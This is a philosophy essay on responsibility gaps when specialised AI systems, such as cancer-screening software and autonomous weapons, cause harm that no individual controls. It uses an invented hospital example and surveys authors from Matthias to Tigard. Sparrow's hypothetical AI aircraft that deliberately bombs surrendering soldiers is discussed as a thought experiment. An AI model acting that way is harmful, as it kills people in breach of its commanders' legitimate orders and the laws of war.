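# Moral responsibility when specialised AI systems produce outcomes no individual controls

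## What moral responsibility requires and what specialised AI changes

A person is morally responsible for an action or an outcome when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Most philosophical work on the subject starts from one person whose action has fairly direct consequences. Programs that learn from data fit that description badly. A hospital may let a program read its scans, and a court may consult a program's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. When the program gets a case wrong and somebody suffers for it, those involved include the company that built the program, the organisation that uses it, the person who gave it the task and the person assigned to oversee it. Each may truthfully say that they could not have prevented the error or could not have known about it.

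Philosophers disagree about who is responsible when a specialised AI system produces an outcome that no individual controls. Some conclude that nobody is. Others think the people who built or used the program are still responsible because they chose to do so, and others think many people share the responsibility. They disagree partly about AI, but at least as much about what responsibility requires.

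### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of moral responsibility name at least two conditions. The control condition requires that a person had suitable control over what happened. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, the relevant facts and the likely results. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates both. John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John knew what the button did and saw Mary, he is to blame. If someone shoved him and his shoulder hit the button, he had no control over the movement that injured her. If he pressed the button freely but thought it was a light switch, he controlled the movement but did not know it would hurt her.

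Ignorance does not always excuse, though. If John worked at the fitness centre and had thrown away the equipment booklet unread, or if he had ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would blame him for what happened to Mary's arm, because his ignorance was his own doing. This is an example of tracing, which grounds responsibility for a later outcome in an earlier choice that the person controlled. Tracing applies to control as well as knowledge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, give the case of someone who does harm while drunk and could have prevented it while still sober.

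Philosophers disagree about how far back tracing can reach. Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that blame for throwing away the booklet has the same requirements as any other blame. John must have known, as he threw it away, that this was wrong and that it might leave him ignorant of something important. If he did not know, we have to look for an earlier lapse, and often there will be none. On this view, an engineer who skips a test without realising that it matters is not blameworthy for what the test would have revealed. Zimmerman's opponents think this is far too lenient, and many of them require only that the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

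Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some would blame John for the broken arm only if he believed that Mary might break her arm, while others think it enough that he believed someone might get hurt. A developer who knows that her program will miss some tumours, but not in which patients, passes the looser test. Whether she passes the strict one depends on whether it is enough to foresee that some patient's tumour will be missed, or whether she would have to foresee the error in this particular patient.

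Other lists of conditions are longer. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, add causation and intention. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks require that the person be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They also distinguish three ways a person can escape blame. Someone with a justification did nothing wrong, like a man who breaks a promise to help a friend move because his own mother needs urgent care. Someone with an excuse did something wrong but is not to blame, because they were coerced or innocently ignorant. Young children are exempt because they are not yet moral agents. The difference between a justification and an excuse matters for AI because people who use a highly accurate system will often claim that they were justified.

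### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings that are easily confused. Causal responsibility means only having brought something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that anyone should blame her for it. Legal responsibility depends on tests that lawmakers and courts set for their own purposes. Under strict liability, for example, a company must pay for the harm its product does whether or not anyone in the company was at fault, so there can be legal responsibility without moral responsibility. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, note that AI raises questions of responsibility in all three senses. This discussion uses the moral sense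 except where it turns to law.

Moral responsibility includes both blameworthiness and answerability. A blameworthy person was at fault and deserves blame. Others can properly demand that an answerable person explain and justify her part in what happened, though her explanation may clear her. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that answerability is serious, since it can oblige a person to account for her actions and perhaps to apologise for the harm. Some philosophers go further and think that much of the worry about AI disappears once it is clear that somebody always owes an explanation. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, doubts this. Explaining how an error came about does not give redress to a patient who wants it.

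Responsibility can also be backward-looking, which concerns who was at fault for something that has already happened, or forward-looking, which concerns who has a duty to do something, such as testing a program before using it or withdrawing it once errors appear. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks connect the two by arguing that once the time for fulfilling a duty has passed, the person who had it becomes a candidate for praise or blame, depending on whether she fulfilled it. But a person can have a duty to repair something that was never her fault, so knowing who must act next may not settle who, if anyone, was to blame.

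### What a specialised system changes

A specialised AI system performs one kind of task, often better than any person, and has no general competence or authority beyond it. People sometimes call such systems superhuman but narrow. AlphaGo Zero, for example, plays the board game Go better than any human being and can do nothing else. Programs that look for cancer in medical images are also narrow. Such a program cannot take into account that the patient has lost weight, or that her sister died of the disease, unless somebody has included this in its input. It also cannot order an operation, and its output affects a patient only because a hospital has decided to act on it.

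Calling a program "superhuman" is a claim about its overall performance. A program that makes fewer mistakes than the best doctors over thousands of cases can still make mistakes that an ordinary doctor would not have made. Usually nobody has a reason to expect that it will make only the mistakes humans make.

Two features of these systems may make the conditions of responsibility harder to meet. The first is that programmers write a learning method rather than the procedure for the task, which the system derives from data. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, describes why some philosophers think this weakens both control and foresight. On their view, the system settles each case more or less independently, so no human decides it and perhaps none could have predicted the result. The second feature is opacity. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, observes that the best-performing systems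 tend to be the hardest to control and understand. If that is right, an organisation that picks a more transparent product gives up some of the accuracy that was its reason for using the system.

Opacity affects users as well as builders. Judges in several American states have based sentencing and parole decisions partly on computer-generated risk scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts how, in 2016, a civil society organisation examined the scores of 7,000 defendants and reported that they predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. The investigation also showed that the judges did not fully understand how the program calculated its probabilities, in part because the method was a trade secret. A judge in that position formally controls the sentence but lacks some of the knowledge she needs to decide it well.

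John pressed the button himself and stood a few steps from Mary. With a specialised AI system the control and the knowledge usually belong to different people, and five parties matter most:

- Data suppliers collect and label the examples from which the system learns. They may never find out what anyone used them for.
- The developer builds and trains the system, decides how to test it, and rarely meets the people whose cases it will later decide.
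- The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use on real cases, for example a hospital. It chooses the product and the rules for working with it.
- The prompter gives the system a particular task. With a chat program this is the person who types the request; with a screening program it is whoever takes the scan and submits it.
- The overseer monitors the outputs and has the power to correct or stop them.

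One person may fill two of these roles, as when a doctor submits a scan and then checks the result. Regulators, managers and resellers can also contribute to the outcome. The number of contributors is itself a difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, and it predates AI.

On Köhler's account, an AI system can be an agent without being morally responsible for what it does. He distinguishes moral agents, who can be responsible for their actions, from minimal agents, such as animals and small children, who pursue goals but cannot be responsible. He counts AlphaGo Zero as a minimal agent because it has internal states that track the position on the board and a state that works as the aim of winning, and it combines them to choose moves. He adds that not every program that uses machine learning is an agent.

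### What a responsibility gap is

A responsibility gap is a case where it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible, or not to the degree that seems called for. Oimann and Tollon trace the term to Matthias, who introduced it in 2004 for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions. Two later, more precise definitions are now the ones usually cited.

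Himmelreich's definition has three parts. There is a gap if and only if

1. a merely minimal agent does something,
2. no one is responsible for it, and
3. a human being who had done the same thing would be responsible for it.

Himmelreich's example is a future military drone whose commander has ordered it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. If a human had chosen the target, that person would probably be responsible, but the drone cannot be. If the commander is not responsible either, there is a responsibility gap. Himmelreich thinks she is at least partly responsible.

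The other definition comes from Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, whose conditions Da Silva quotes and builds on. On this definition, a gap exists when it seems fitting to hold one or more people accountable for something to a certain degree, but either there is no candidate or the candidates are accountable to a lesser degree than the case seems to demand. So a gap can exist even when several people are partly to blame. One of Da Silva's cases is the ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy. Individuals were partly to blame, but their shares of blame together seemed less than the disaster warranted, and the courts could not identify anyone who was seriously enough at fault.

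Neither definition counts every misfortune as a responsibility gap. If a flood destroys a house even though the authorities took all reasonable precautions, there is no gap on Himmelreich's definition because a river is not even a minimal agent. There is none on da Silva's because, although the owner may well want somebody to blame, it would be unreasonable to expect that anyone should be to blame. If the authorities had neglected the dyke, there would be no gap either, because they would be to blame for ordinary negligence.

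The two definitions can give different answers about software. An image classifier that turns a scan into a number has no obvious goals, so it may not be an agent even in Köhler's undemanding sense. Himmelreich's definition would then treat its errors like floods, however strongly people felt that someone should answer for them. Under the mismatch definition, the answer depends on whether that feeling is reasonable, not on whether the classifier is an agent. Himmelreich's definition is also too broad, as he admits. A fox that kills a farmer's hens is a minimal agent, and nobody is responsible for the killing, though a human who did the same would be. Few people see a moral problem there, so Himmelreich hesitates to call gaps a problem in themselves. The mismatch definition seems more useful for specialised AI because it allows for degrees and does not require a theory of machine agency.

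Much here depends on the word "fitting". Oimann and Tollon point to an old division between two views. On one, facts about a person's control and knowledge settle whether she is responsible, and other people's resentment is at best evidence of those facts. On the other, which goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", the practice of holding one another responsible makes people responsible. Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors on responsibility gaps and found none who combined Strawson's view with a belief that gaps exist. This is perhaps unsurprising, because if the practice makes people responsible, it is hard to see how nobody could be responsible when everyone rightly wants to hold someone responsible.

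### An invented example: the forty patients

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. Of the people a hospital screens, 1,000 have cancer. When doctors alone read the scans, they miss 200 of these patients. The hospital then buys a specialised screening system, which misses 120. The four possible combinations look like this:

| | Doctors would have caught it | Doctors would have missed it | Total |
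| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System catches it | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| System misses it | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

A radiographer takes each scan and submits it to the system. A doctor sees the results and may overrule them, but in this example she lets every negative result stand. If doctors also read every scan independently, and the hospital followed up whatever either they or the system found, only 80 patients would be missed, but the system would have saved the doctors no work. The example leaves out false alarms, although they can do real harm.

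The hospital can defend its decision by pointing to total misses, which fall by 80. The system catches 120 patients whom doctors would have missed, but it misses 40 whom doctors would have caught, and the change leaves those 40 much worse off. Both the system and doctors would have missed a separate 80 patients. These patients are no worse off than before, and a doctor who overlooked one of their tumours might have a good excuse. A doctor who overlooked a tumour in one of the 40 would more plausibly be at fault, because those tumours were visible to a doctor.

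No one can tell from the list of 120 missed patients which 40 had cancers that a doctor would have found. Identifying them would take a second reading by doctors who had not seen the system's result. Without one, a patient on the list can learn only that there was a one in three chance that a doctor would have found her cancer.

Suppose that one of the 40 does find out, and complains that any competent doctor would have seen the tumour. The hospital can reply that going back to doctors alone would mean 80 more missed cancers for every 1,000. This is a justification rather than an excuse, because the hospital is claiming that it did nothing wrong by adopting the system. If that is right, the patient has to complain about something else, such as the data, the tests before release, or the doctor who let the result stand. The developer can say that she knew there would be errors but not which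 patients they would affect. The radiographer submitted the scan correctly, and the overseeing doctor accepted a result from a system that is right more often than she is. This leaves the question of who, if anyone, is responsible for the 40.

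## The view that no one is responsible

One answer is that nobody is responsible for the 40. The best-known argument for an answer of this kind comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It concerns machines that learn, and it has four steps:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for something only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
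2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by specifying in a manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for what happens when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.
3. If a machine goes on learning while people use it, the manufacturer can no longer specify or predict what it will do, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control.
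4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for what the machine does.

Common knowledge can take the place of a printed manual. Everybody knows how to use a candle, so someone who burns down their house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle across Mars, radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle is lost in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. He worries that such cases will multiply as people come to depend on learning machines, until the ordinary ways of assigning responsibility no longer work.

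His clearest example is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost to his company. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation, and may even be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the minimum. But that proof would not have enabled the manufacturer to predict or prevent this delay.

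Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it raises more false alarms, which can cause healthy people great distress and expense. He thinks nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm, since the programmer did the best he could and everyone knew the program's limitations in advance. Society has decided to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the harms.

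This example fits the argument less well than the elevator does. The programmer chose which way the program would err and knew there would be false alarms. If he is blameless, it is because his choice was reasonable and therefore justified, which has little to do with a loss of control. With the 40 patients, the system made the opposite error and overlooked their cancers. The developer could probably have made the system miss fewer tumours by accepting more false alarms. Whether she should have done so depends on how much harm the extra false alarms would have caused.

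### How programmers lose control

Matthias supports the claim about lost control with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every instruction herself can inspect the program line by line, explain how it works and correct it, and any error is hers. If she instead writes logical rules and leaves the computer to search for conclusions that follow from them, she no longer decides the order in which it applies the rules, but she can still read and change each one.

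The programmer cannot do even that with a neural network. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights until its outputs are close to the right ones. What it has learned is spread across all the weights, and nobody can tell what it is by inspecting them. The programmer can find out how the network behaves only by giving it test cases.

Testing is also less informative when a system keeps learning in use. The elevator system improves by trial and error (a method called reinforcement learning), so its makers have to allow some errors, and a test result may soon be out of date. In genetic programming, a computer generates many candidate programs and recombines the most successful ones, so the designer does not write the final program. Lastly, some programs act where their makers cannot see them, for example on the internet or on another planet, so the makers may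 hear of a fault too late to intervene.

Matthias gives two reasons why a person may be unable to supervise the machine. The machine may have information that the operator lacks, as a car's navigation computer does, or it may act too fast and on too many variables for a person to keep up, as when one program controls sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building. He adds that the lung-cancer program was meant for places with no experienced pathologist, so nobody there could check every diagnosis. If an expert could be found for every machine, the machine would be unnecessary.

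That is true of a remote clinic, but the hospital in the invented example has doctors who can read scans. Matthias says that supervision may be impossible for economic reasons, but a hospital that could pay for second readings and decides not to has made a choice, and patients can ask its managers to defend it. How many errors doctors would catch by checking is a separate, empirical question.

### Systems that stop learning before use

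Matthias expected that practically useful systems would have to learn while in use. In medicine this has mostly not happened. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on regulating such devices. Manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation, and any later change requires validation and regulatory assessment. *Who moved my scan?* explains that developers often switch off a system's ability to learn when a hospital starts using it, because they might otherwise need new FDA approval. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China does not allow learning in use at all and requires identical inputs to produce identical results.

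Locked systems do change when the manufacturer releases a new version. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* distinguishes these periodic updates from continuous learning. The difference matters because a manufacturer can test an update before anybody uses it. Medical systems that learned continuously would fit the elevator argument much better. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that such systems can change over time and come to differ from one hospital to another.

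So only part of the argument about lost control still applies to a locked screening system. Nobody can read from the weights why the system cleared a particular scan. But the hospital uses the same system that the developer tested, and both can run it on old scans where they know who had cancer. They can count the misses and look for patterns, and as long as the patients and scanners stay much the same, they can estimate fairly well how often it will fail, but they cannot know which patients it will fail. They are much less ignorant than the manufacturer of the elevator, and it is doubtful that so little ignorance can excuse them.

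### Autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by elimination in *Killer Robots*. Unlike Himmelreich's drone, which bombs surrendering soldiers by mistake, the AI-controlled aircraft in Sparrow's case bombs them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. This would be a war crime if a human pilot had done it, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial.

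Sparrow considers the programmers first. They are to blame if they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever decides to use it anyway. But if they were careful, and the weapon has learned from experience to make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, he thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

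The next candidate for responsibility is the officer who ordered the mission. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will go astray, and she is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks this reasoning no longer applies once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because her orders then influence what it does without determining it.

The remaining candidate is the machine, which could be responsible only if it could be punished. Sparrow holds that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy or remorse. An army could withhold a robot's wages or destroy it, but it is hard to imagine the robot suffering as a result. If it could suffer in that way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as serious as sending a human soldier.

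Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Naming an officer in advance would not help, since it would be unfair to punish her for something she could not control. Matthias, by contrast, thinks that we cannot do without learning machines and must find a way to live with the gap in responsibility.

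The argument by elimination probably does not work for a screening system. Sparrow allows that if a weapon is autonomous only in that nobody can always predict what it will do, it may be similar enough to artillery that the officer remains responsible. He thought this was true of the weapons that existed in 2007. His argument is about machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values, whereas a program that sorts scans is only unpredictable in individual cases. By Sparrow's reasoning, the hospital is therefore in much the same position as the artillery officer.

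### From unpredictable errors to no responsibility

Even if no one could have predicted this error, it does not follow that no one is responsible for it. Suppose a man throws bricks off a roof into a busy street. He cannot predict which brick will hit somebody, or whom, but if one of them kills a cyclist, he is plainly to blame. To conclude that no one is responsible, one must also assume that people are responsible only for the particular harms they could have predicted, and this would excuse almost everyone who acts recklessly.

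Matthias writes in a footnote that even if we know that 97 percent of elevators operate within one percent of their best performance, this does not guarantee that a given elevator will make no error, so it does not help to settle who is responsible. He is right that it is no guarantee, but a person can be responsible for taking a risk without being certain how it will turn out.

However, the hospital had a good reason to buy the system, unlike the man who threw bricks off the roof. If it tested the system properly, and if 80 fewer missed cancers justify the change, then perhaps nobody is to blame for the 40. This would agree with Matthias's conclusion but not with his reason for it, because the hospital controlled whether to take the risk. The difference matters to a patient who complains, because she can contest a justification, for instance by asking to see the results of the hospital's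 tests or asking why no doctor reread the negative scans.

The excuse is most convincing when nobody could have foreseen even the type of error. Suppose a new skin cream leaves a faint trace on the images, which makes the system miss tumours that any doctor would see. If no reasonable test would have revealed this, the developer and the hospital have a real excuse for the first few patients. They lose it once they have learned of those cases, or should have. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) go further and argue that a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. They are less sure about developers, who have less say in such decisions.

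Matthias concedes that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling the elevator if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He thinks this is a different matter from who is responsible for what the elevator did on that particular day. He adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

If tracing works, the two matters are hard to separate. John would be to blame for the broken arm as well as for discarding the booklet. Similarly, a manufacturer who conceals that his elevators sometimes strand people seems responsible for the missed meeting, at least if the executive would have left earlier had he known. The lack of a safer system may justify selling this one, but it does not justify concealing the danger.

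A different problem arises if the developer honestly warns in the manual that the screening system misses 12 percent of cancers. If a developer passes control to the operator through the manual, the hospital might now be responsible for all 120 misses. Matthias could answer that a miss rate gives the hospital too little control, because it does not specify how the system will treat any given scan.

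The 12 percent figure also leaves out what matters most to the 40. A hospital that compares it only with its doctors' overall miss rate may think the system can only improve on the doctors. If neither the developer nor the hospital arranged the second reading that would have shown otherwise, they may have caused their own ignorance.

### The retribution gap

Even when someone was partly at fault, the fault may seem too small for the harm. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that when people suffer harm, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and that many philosophers of law think they are right to do so. He argues that as robots take over more activities, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But the robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers will often have neither intended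 the harm nor been reckless about it. The result is what Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but no one deserves it.

Danaher distinguishes the retribution gap from a gap in compensation, which is easier to close. Strict liability or a public insurance fund can compensate a victim, but neither makes anyone deserve punishment. He thinks people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, so a developer who was merely careless in testing the screening system would not deserve it. There could then be a retribution gap for the 40 even though the developer was to blame for them. Large teams make such a gap more likely, because any blame may be spread thinly over many people.

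One could try to close the gap by making senior managers answer for their company's robots, as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher doubts this would be just. He gives the example of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. After the Second World War, the victors executed Yamashita for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

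A believer in retribution might object that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries about what people may do when they want to punish someone and find nobody who deserves it. They may pick a scapegoat or lose respect for the law. In the hospital, the most likely scapegoat is the overseeing doctor, because she saw the result and could have overruled it. Danaher also thinks, however, that the gap might make people more willing to listen to opponents of retribution.

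*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) gives a more radical reply, a debunking argument against the intuitions behind the desire for retribution. Such an argument explains where a belief comes from in a way that removes our reason for trusting it. If this one succeeds, a patient's wish to see someone punished is not evidence that anyone should be. But people who don't know the argument will still be angry, and their anger is enough to raise Danaher's worry about scapegoats.

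### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists for treating the responsibility gap as new and intractable while looking only at blame. They argue that there are at least four gaps, with different causes, and that a system can produce some without the others.

The gap discussed so far is a culpability gap, in which everyone who contributed to a harm has a legitimate excuse. In the screening example, the developer, the hospital, the radiographer and the doctor might each have an excuse for what happened to one of the 40 patients. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that large bureaucracies and companies can produce such a gap even without a machine that learns, although opaque software makes it more likely. They fear that people who can always find an excuse will take less care.

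In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain to one another why they acted as they did. Suppose the patient asks her doctor why the hospital told her that her scan was clear. The doctor can explain why she relied on the system, but not why the system cleared this scan. The gap in this case is therefore partial, and a system that showed its reasoning might narrow it without changing how much anyone is to blame for the error.

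A public accountability gap concerns the duty of public bodies to explain their decisions to citizens. If the hospital belongs to a public health service, citizens may want to know who decided how suspicious a scan must look before the system flags it. It may have been an engineer at a private company that treats the details as a trade secret. A private hospital would have no such duty to the public, though it would still owe its patients an explanation.

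The active responsibility gap exists when people do not realise that they have a duty to prevent future harm, or know it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. The hospital may assume that the developer keeps track of missed cancers while the developer assumes that the hospital does. Or the doctor may know that she should recheck some of the negative scans, but her managers have given her no time to do it. In either case, nobody is likely to find out that doctors would have caught 40 of the cancers.

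Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to address all four gaps together through meaningful human control, which requires, among other things, that at least one person understands both the system and her own role in it. The gaps affect one another. An active responsibility gap can open before anyone is harmed, and closing it may prevent a culpability gap later. Suppose the hospital had given one doctor the time and the duty to reread a sample of negative scans every month. If she had neglected this duty, she would be at least partly to blame for the tumours the system missed after the point when rereading would have revealed the problem. If she had reported the problem and the managers had ignored her, the managers would be to blame.

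## The view that developers and deployers remain responsible

Many philosophers think that Matthias and Sparrow gave up on human responsibility too early. In their view, the people who build a system or put it to use are to blame for the harm it does if they were careless. If nobody was careless, nobody is to blame, and there is nothing puzzling about that. One can put the argument as a dilemma:

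1. Either the developer or the deployer could reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm, or neither could.
2. If one of them could, whoever released or used the system without due care is at fault.
3. If neither could, the harm was an accident, and it would be wrong to blame anybody for it.
4. Either way, somebody bears whatever blame is fitting, so none is missing.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there are no responsibility gaps. Their "indirect-blame point" is that philosophers often overlook people who had no control when the harm occurred but could have prevented it earlier. Their "no-blame point" is that people with a good justification or excuse are usually not to blame, and sometimes everyone involved has one.

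The dilemma does not cover a deployer that foresees a kind of harm, takes every reasonable precaution, and goes ahead because the benefits are greater. This deployer has taken due care, so it is not at fault under the second step, but it also foresaw the harm, so the third step does not apply. Defenders of the view have to add that such a deployer is justified and therefore not to blame. The case of the 40 patients may be an example.

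### Negligence, recklessness and foresight

A person is reckless if she knowingly takes an unreasonable risk with other people's safety. She is negligent if she fails to notice a risk, or does too little about it, when a reasonable person in her position would have done better. The developer is reckless if her tests show that the screening system misses far more tumours on images from older scanners, and she sells it without a warning to a hospital that has only older scanners. She is negligent if she never tested it on images from older scanners, although she knew that many hospitals use them. In both cases she was at fault months before the system cleared a particular scan, when she still had control, and tracing connects this earlier fault to the later harm.

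*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates tracing with a driver who has epilepsy. She has a seizure, loses control of the car and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not steer and did not know that a seizure was about to happen, but she knew that she might have one at the wheel, was able to weigh this risk against her wish to drive, and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that she is responsible for the injury, though not that anyone must punish her. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible if it kills civilians. The chapter also uses Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers but draws the opposite conclusion from it, because if a child soldier kills civilians, we hold the officer who recruited the child responsible.

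The driver foresaw accidents of this kind, though not this particular one. There is good reason to think that this is enough for responsibility, because people take precautions against kinds of harm. A hospital can have doctors reread a sample of scans, but it cannot take a precaution against missing one particular tumour, because if it knew which one, it would treat the patient.

A person can be responsible for a kind of harm she did not foresee, if she should have foreseen it. A driver who causes an accident by running a red light is responsible even if she did not know the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. A text published by HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, applies this to lethal autonomous weapons. It holds that politicians and commanders are morally responsible if they knew or should have known that such weapons might unpredictably kill many people, even if there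 is a gap in legal responsibility.

Himmelreich thinks the standard of foresight is plausibly higher when the stakes are higher and when a person's role involves making decisions that affect others. On this view, unpredictability is a poor excuse, because a developer who cannot tell how her system will treat a given scan has more reason to test it on many scans and think about what could go wrong.

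Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. Himmelreich remarks that anyone can foresee that mistakes might happen, but if that were enough, no harm would be unforeseeable. Nobody could have foreseen that the skin cream would hide tumours from the system, yet a missed tumour is the most foreseeable harm that a screening system can do. Which description counts seems to depend on what precautions were available. The cream is a better excuse for the developer, who could not reasonably have tested for it, than for the hospital, which could have reread a sample of negative scans every month to guard against missed tumours whatever their cause.

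### Königs and truly autonomous machines

Peter Königs defended a similar view in a 2022 paper that Champagne quotes and criticises in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025). Königs holds that if negligent, reckless or malicious behaviour leads to harm, the manufacturer, programmer or operator who behaved that way is clearly to blame. A vehicle's unpredictable behaviour does not excuse its engineer, who should do more to foresee and limit the danger. Responsibility gaps could arise only where the harm was not due to carelessness or malice, and Königs thinks we need not worry much about those.

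Champagne replies that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous agent will do, just as parents cannot with their adult children. If the manufacturer had a say in what a robot did on a particular occasion, the robot was not truly autonomous. Champagne also asks what evidence of a manufacturer's negligence we have apart from the harm its robot has done. He thinks the charge is misplaced if nobody can link that harm to what the manufacturer did or intended.

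Champagne objects for the same reason to an analogy by Huzeyfe Demirtas, in which a soldier takes all reasonable precautions, shoots an arrow into a war zone and kills someone. Demirtas thinks the soldier is not responsible for the death, and neither are soldiers who deploy AI carefully. Champagne replies that an arrow does not decide where to fly. He prefers to compare autonomous robots to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who choose their own direction. He doubts that we could justly hold a police officer responsible for where such bullets went.

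The revolver example seems to support Königs more than Champagne. In the film the detective throws the gun away, and an officer who knew about the bullets and fired it in a crowded street would be seriously to blame. Champagne accepts that we could refuse to release autonomous robots, or demand that the people who release them answer for what happens. Evidence such as the manufacturer's test records is also a better sign of negligence than the harm itself. A company that released a dangerous robot untested would be negligent even if the robot never hurt anyone. In any case, Champagne's argument concerns only machines with something like free will, which a screening system does not have.

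### What a commander controls

Himmelreich does not rely on tracing. He accepts that responsibility requires control and argues that the commander of an autonomous drone has enough of it. On his account, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if

1. there is an order she can give,
2. the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave the order, and
3. it would not occur in any of them if she did not.

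A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound controls whether the drone bombs it. Suppose she instead orders the drone to patrol a large region, out of radio contact, and attack legitimate targets. She then controls whether there is any risk of a bombing, but not whether the drone bombs a particular target, because in some similar situations it would have chosen another target or none. Himmelreich calls this risk a probabilistic outcome. Here, the outcome is that the drone patrols and bombs either some target or none, which occurs only if she gives the order.

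He then sets out three claims that cannot all be true. In the case of the surrendering soldiers, they are:

1. The commander does not control whether the drone bombs these particular soldiers.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the bombing of these particular soldiers.

Some philosophers reject the first claim because they have a less demanding idea of control. Those who accept tracing reject the second, as do those who accept moral luck, the idea that a person can be responsible for outcomes beyond her control. Himmelreich rejects the third. He thinks the commander is responsible for taking the risk but not, strictly speaking, for the bombing of these soldiers.

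To make this more plausible, he imagines a killer with two people at his mercy and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer starts the machine, and one of the two dies. He controlled whether one of them would die, though not which one, and nobody would excuse him.

The commander, unlike the killer, meant well, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue commander. She sends rangers to save an injured climber, although everyone knows the rescue is risky, and the climber and one of the rangers die. The rescue commander has to answer for her decision, but she is blameworthy only if it was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich thinks much the same is true of a weapon that kills prisoners deliberately, as Sparrow's aircraft does. An officer who deploys such a weapon takes the risk that it will act maliciously as well as the risk that it will make a mistake.

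Himmelreich does not fully address another difference between the killer and the drone's commander. Once the killer has started his machine, somebody will certainly die, while the drone may return without bombing anyone. The outcome the commander controls includes this possibility, so her control amounts to little more than having sent the drone. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a harm can be and still belong to the outcome she controls.

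In this respect, the hospital is more like the killer. Among 1,000 people with cancer, the system will almost certainly miss some whose cancer doctors would have caught. There would be no such patients if doctors read every scan, so by Himmelreich's definition the hospital controls whether there are any, though not who they are. It does not control, in the same sense, whether it misses any cancers at all, because doctors would miss some too.

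### Several ways of holding people responsible

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard argues that technology has not opened a responsibility gap. He therefore disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt the development of AI systems and with optimists who want to bridge the gap. Oimann and Tollon explain that he follows Strawson and stresses how varied and adaptable our practices of holding one another responsible are.

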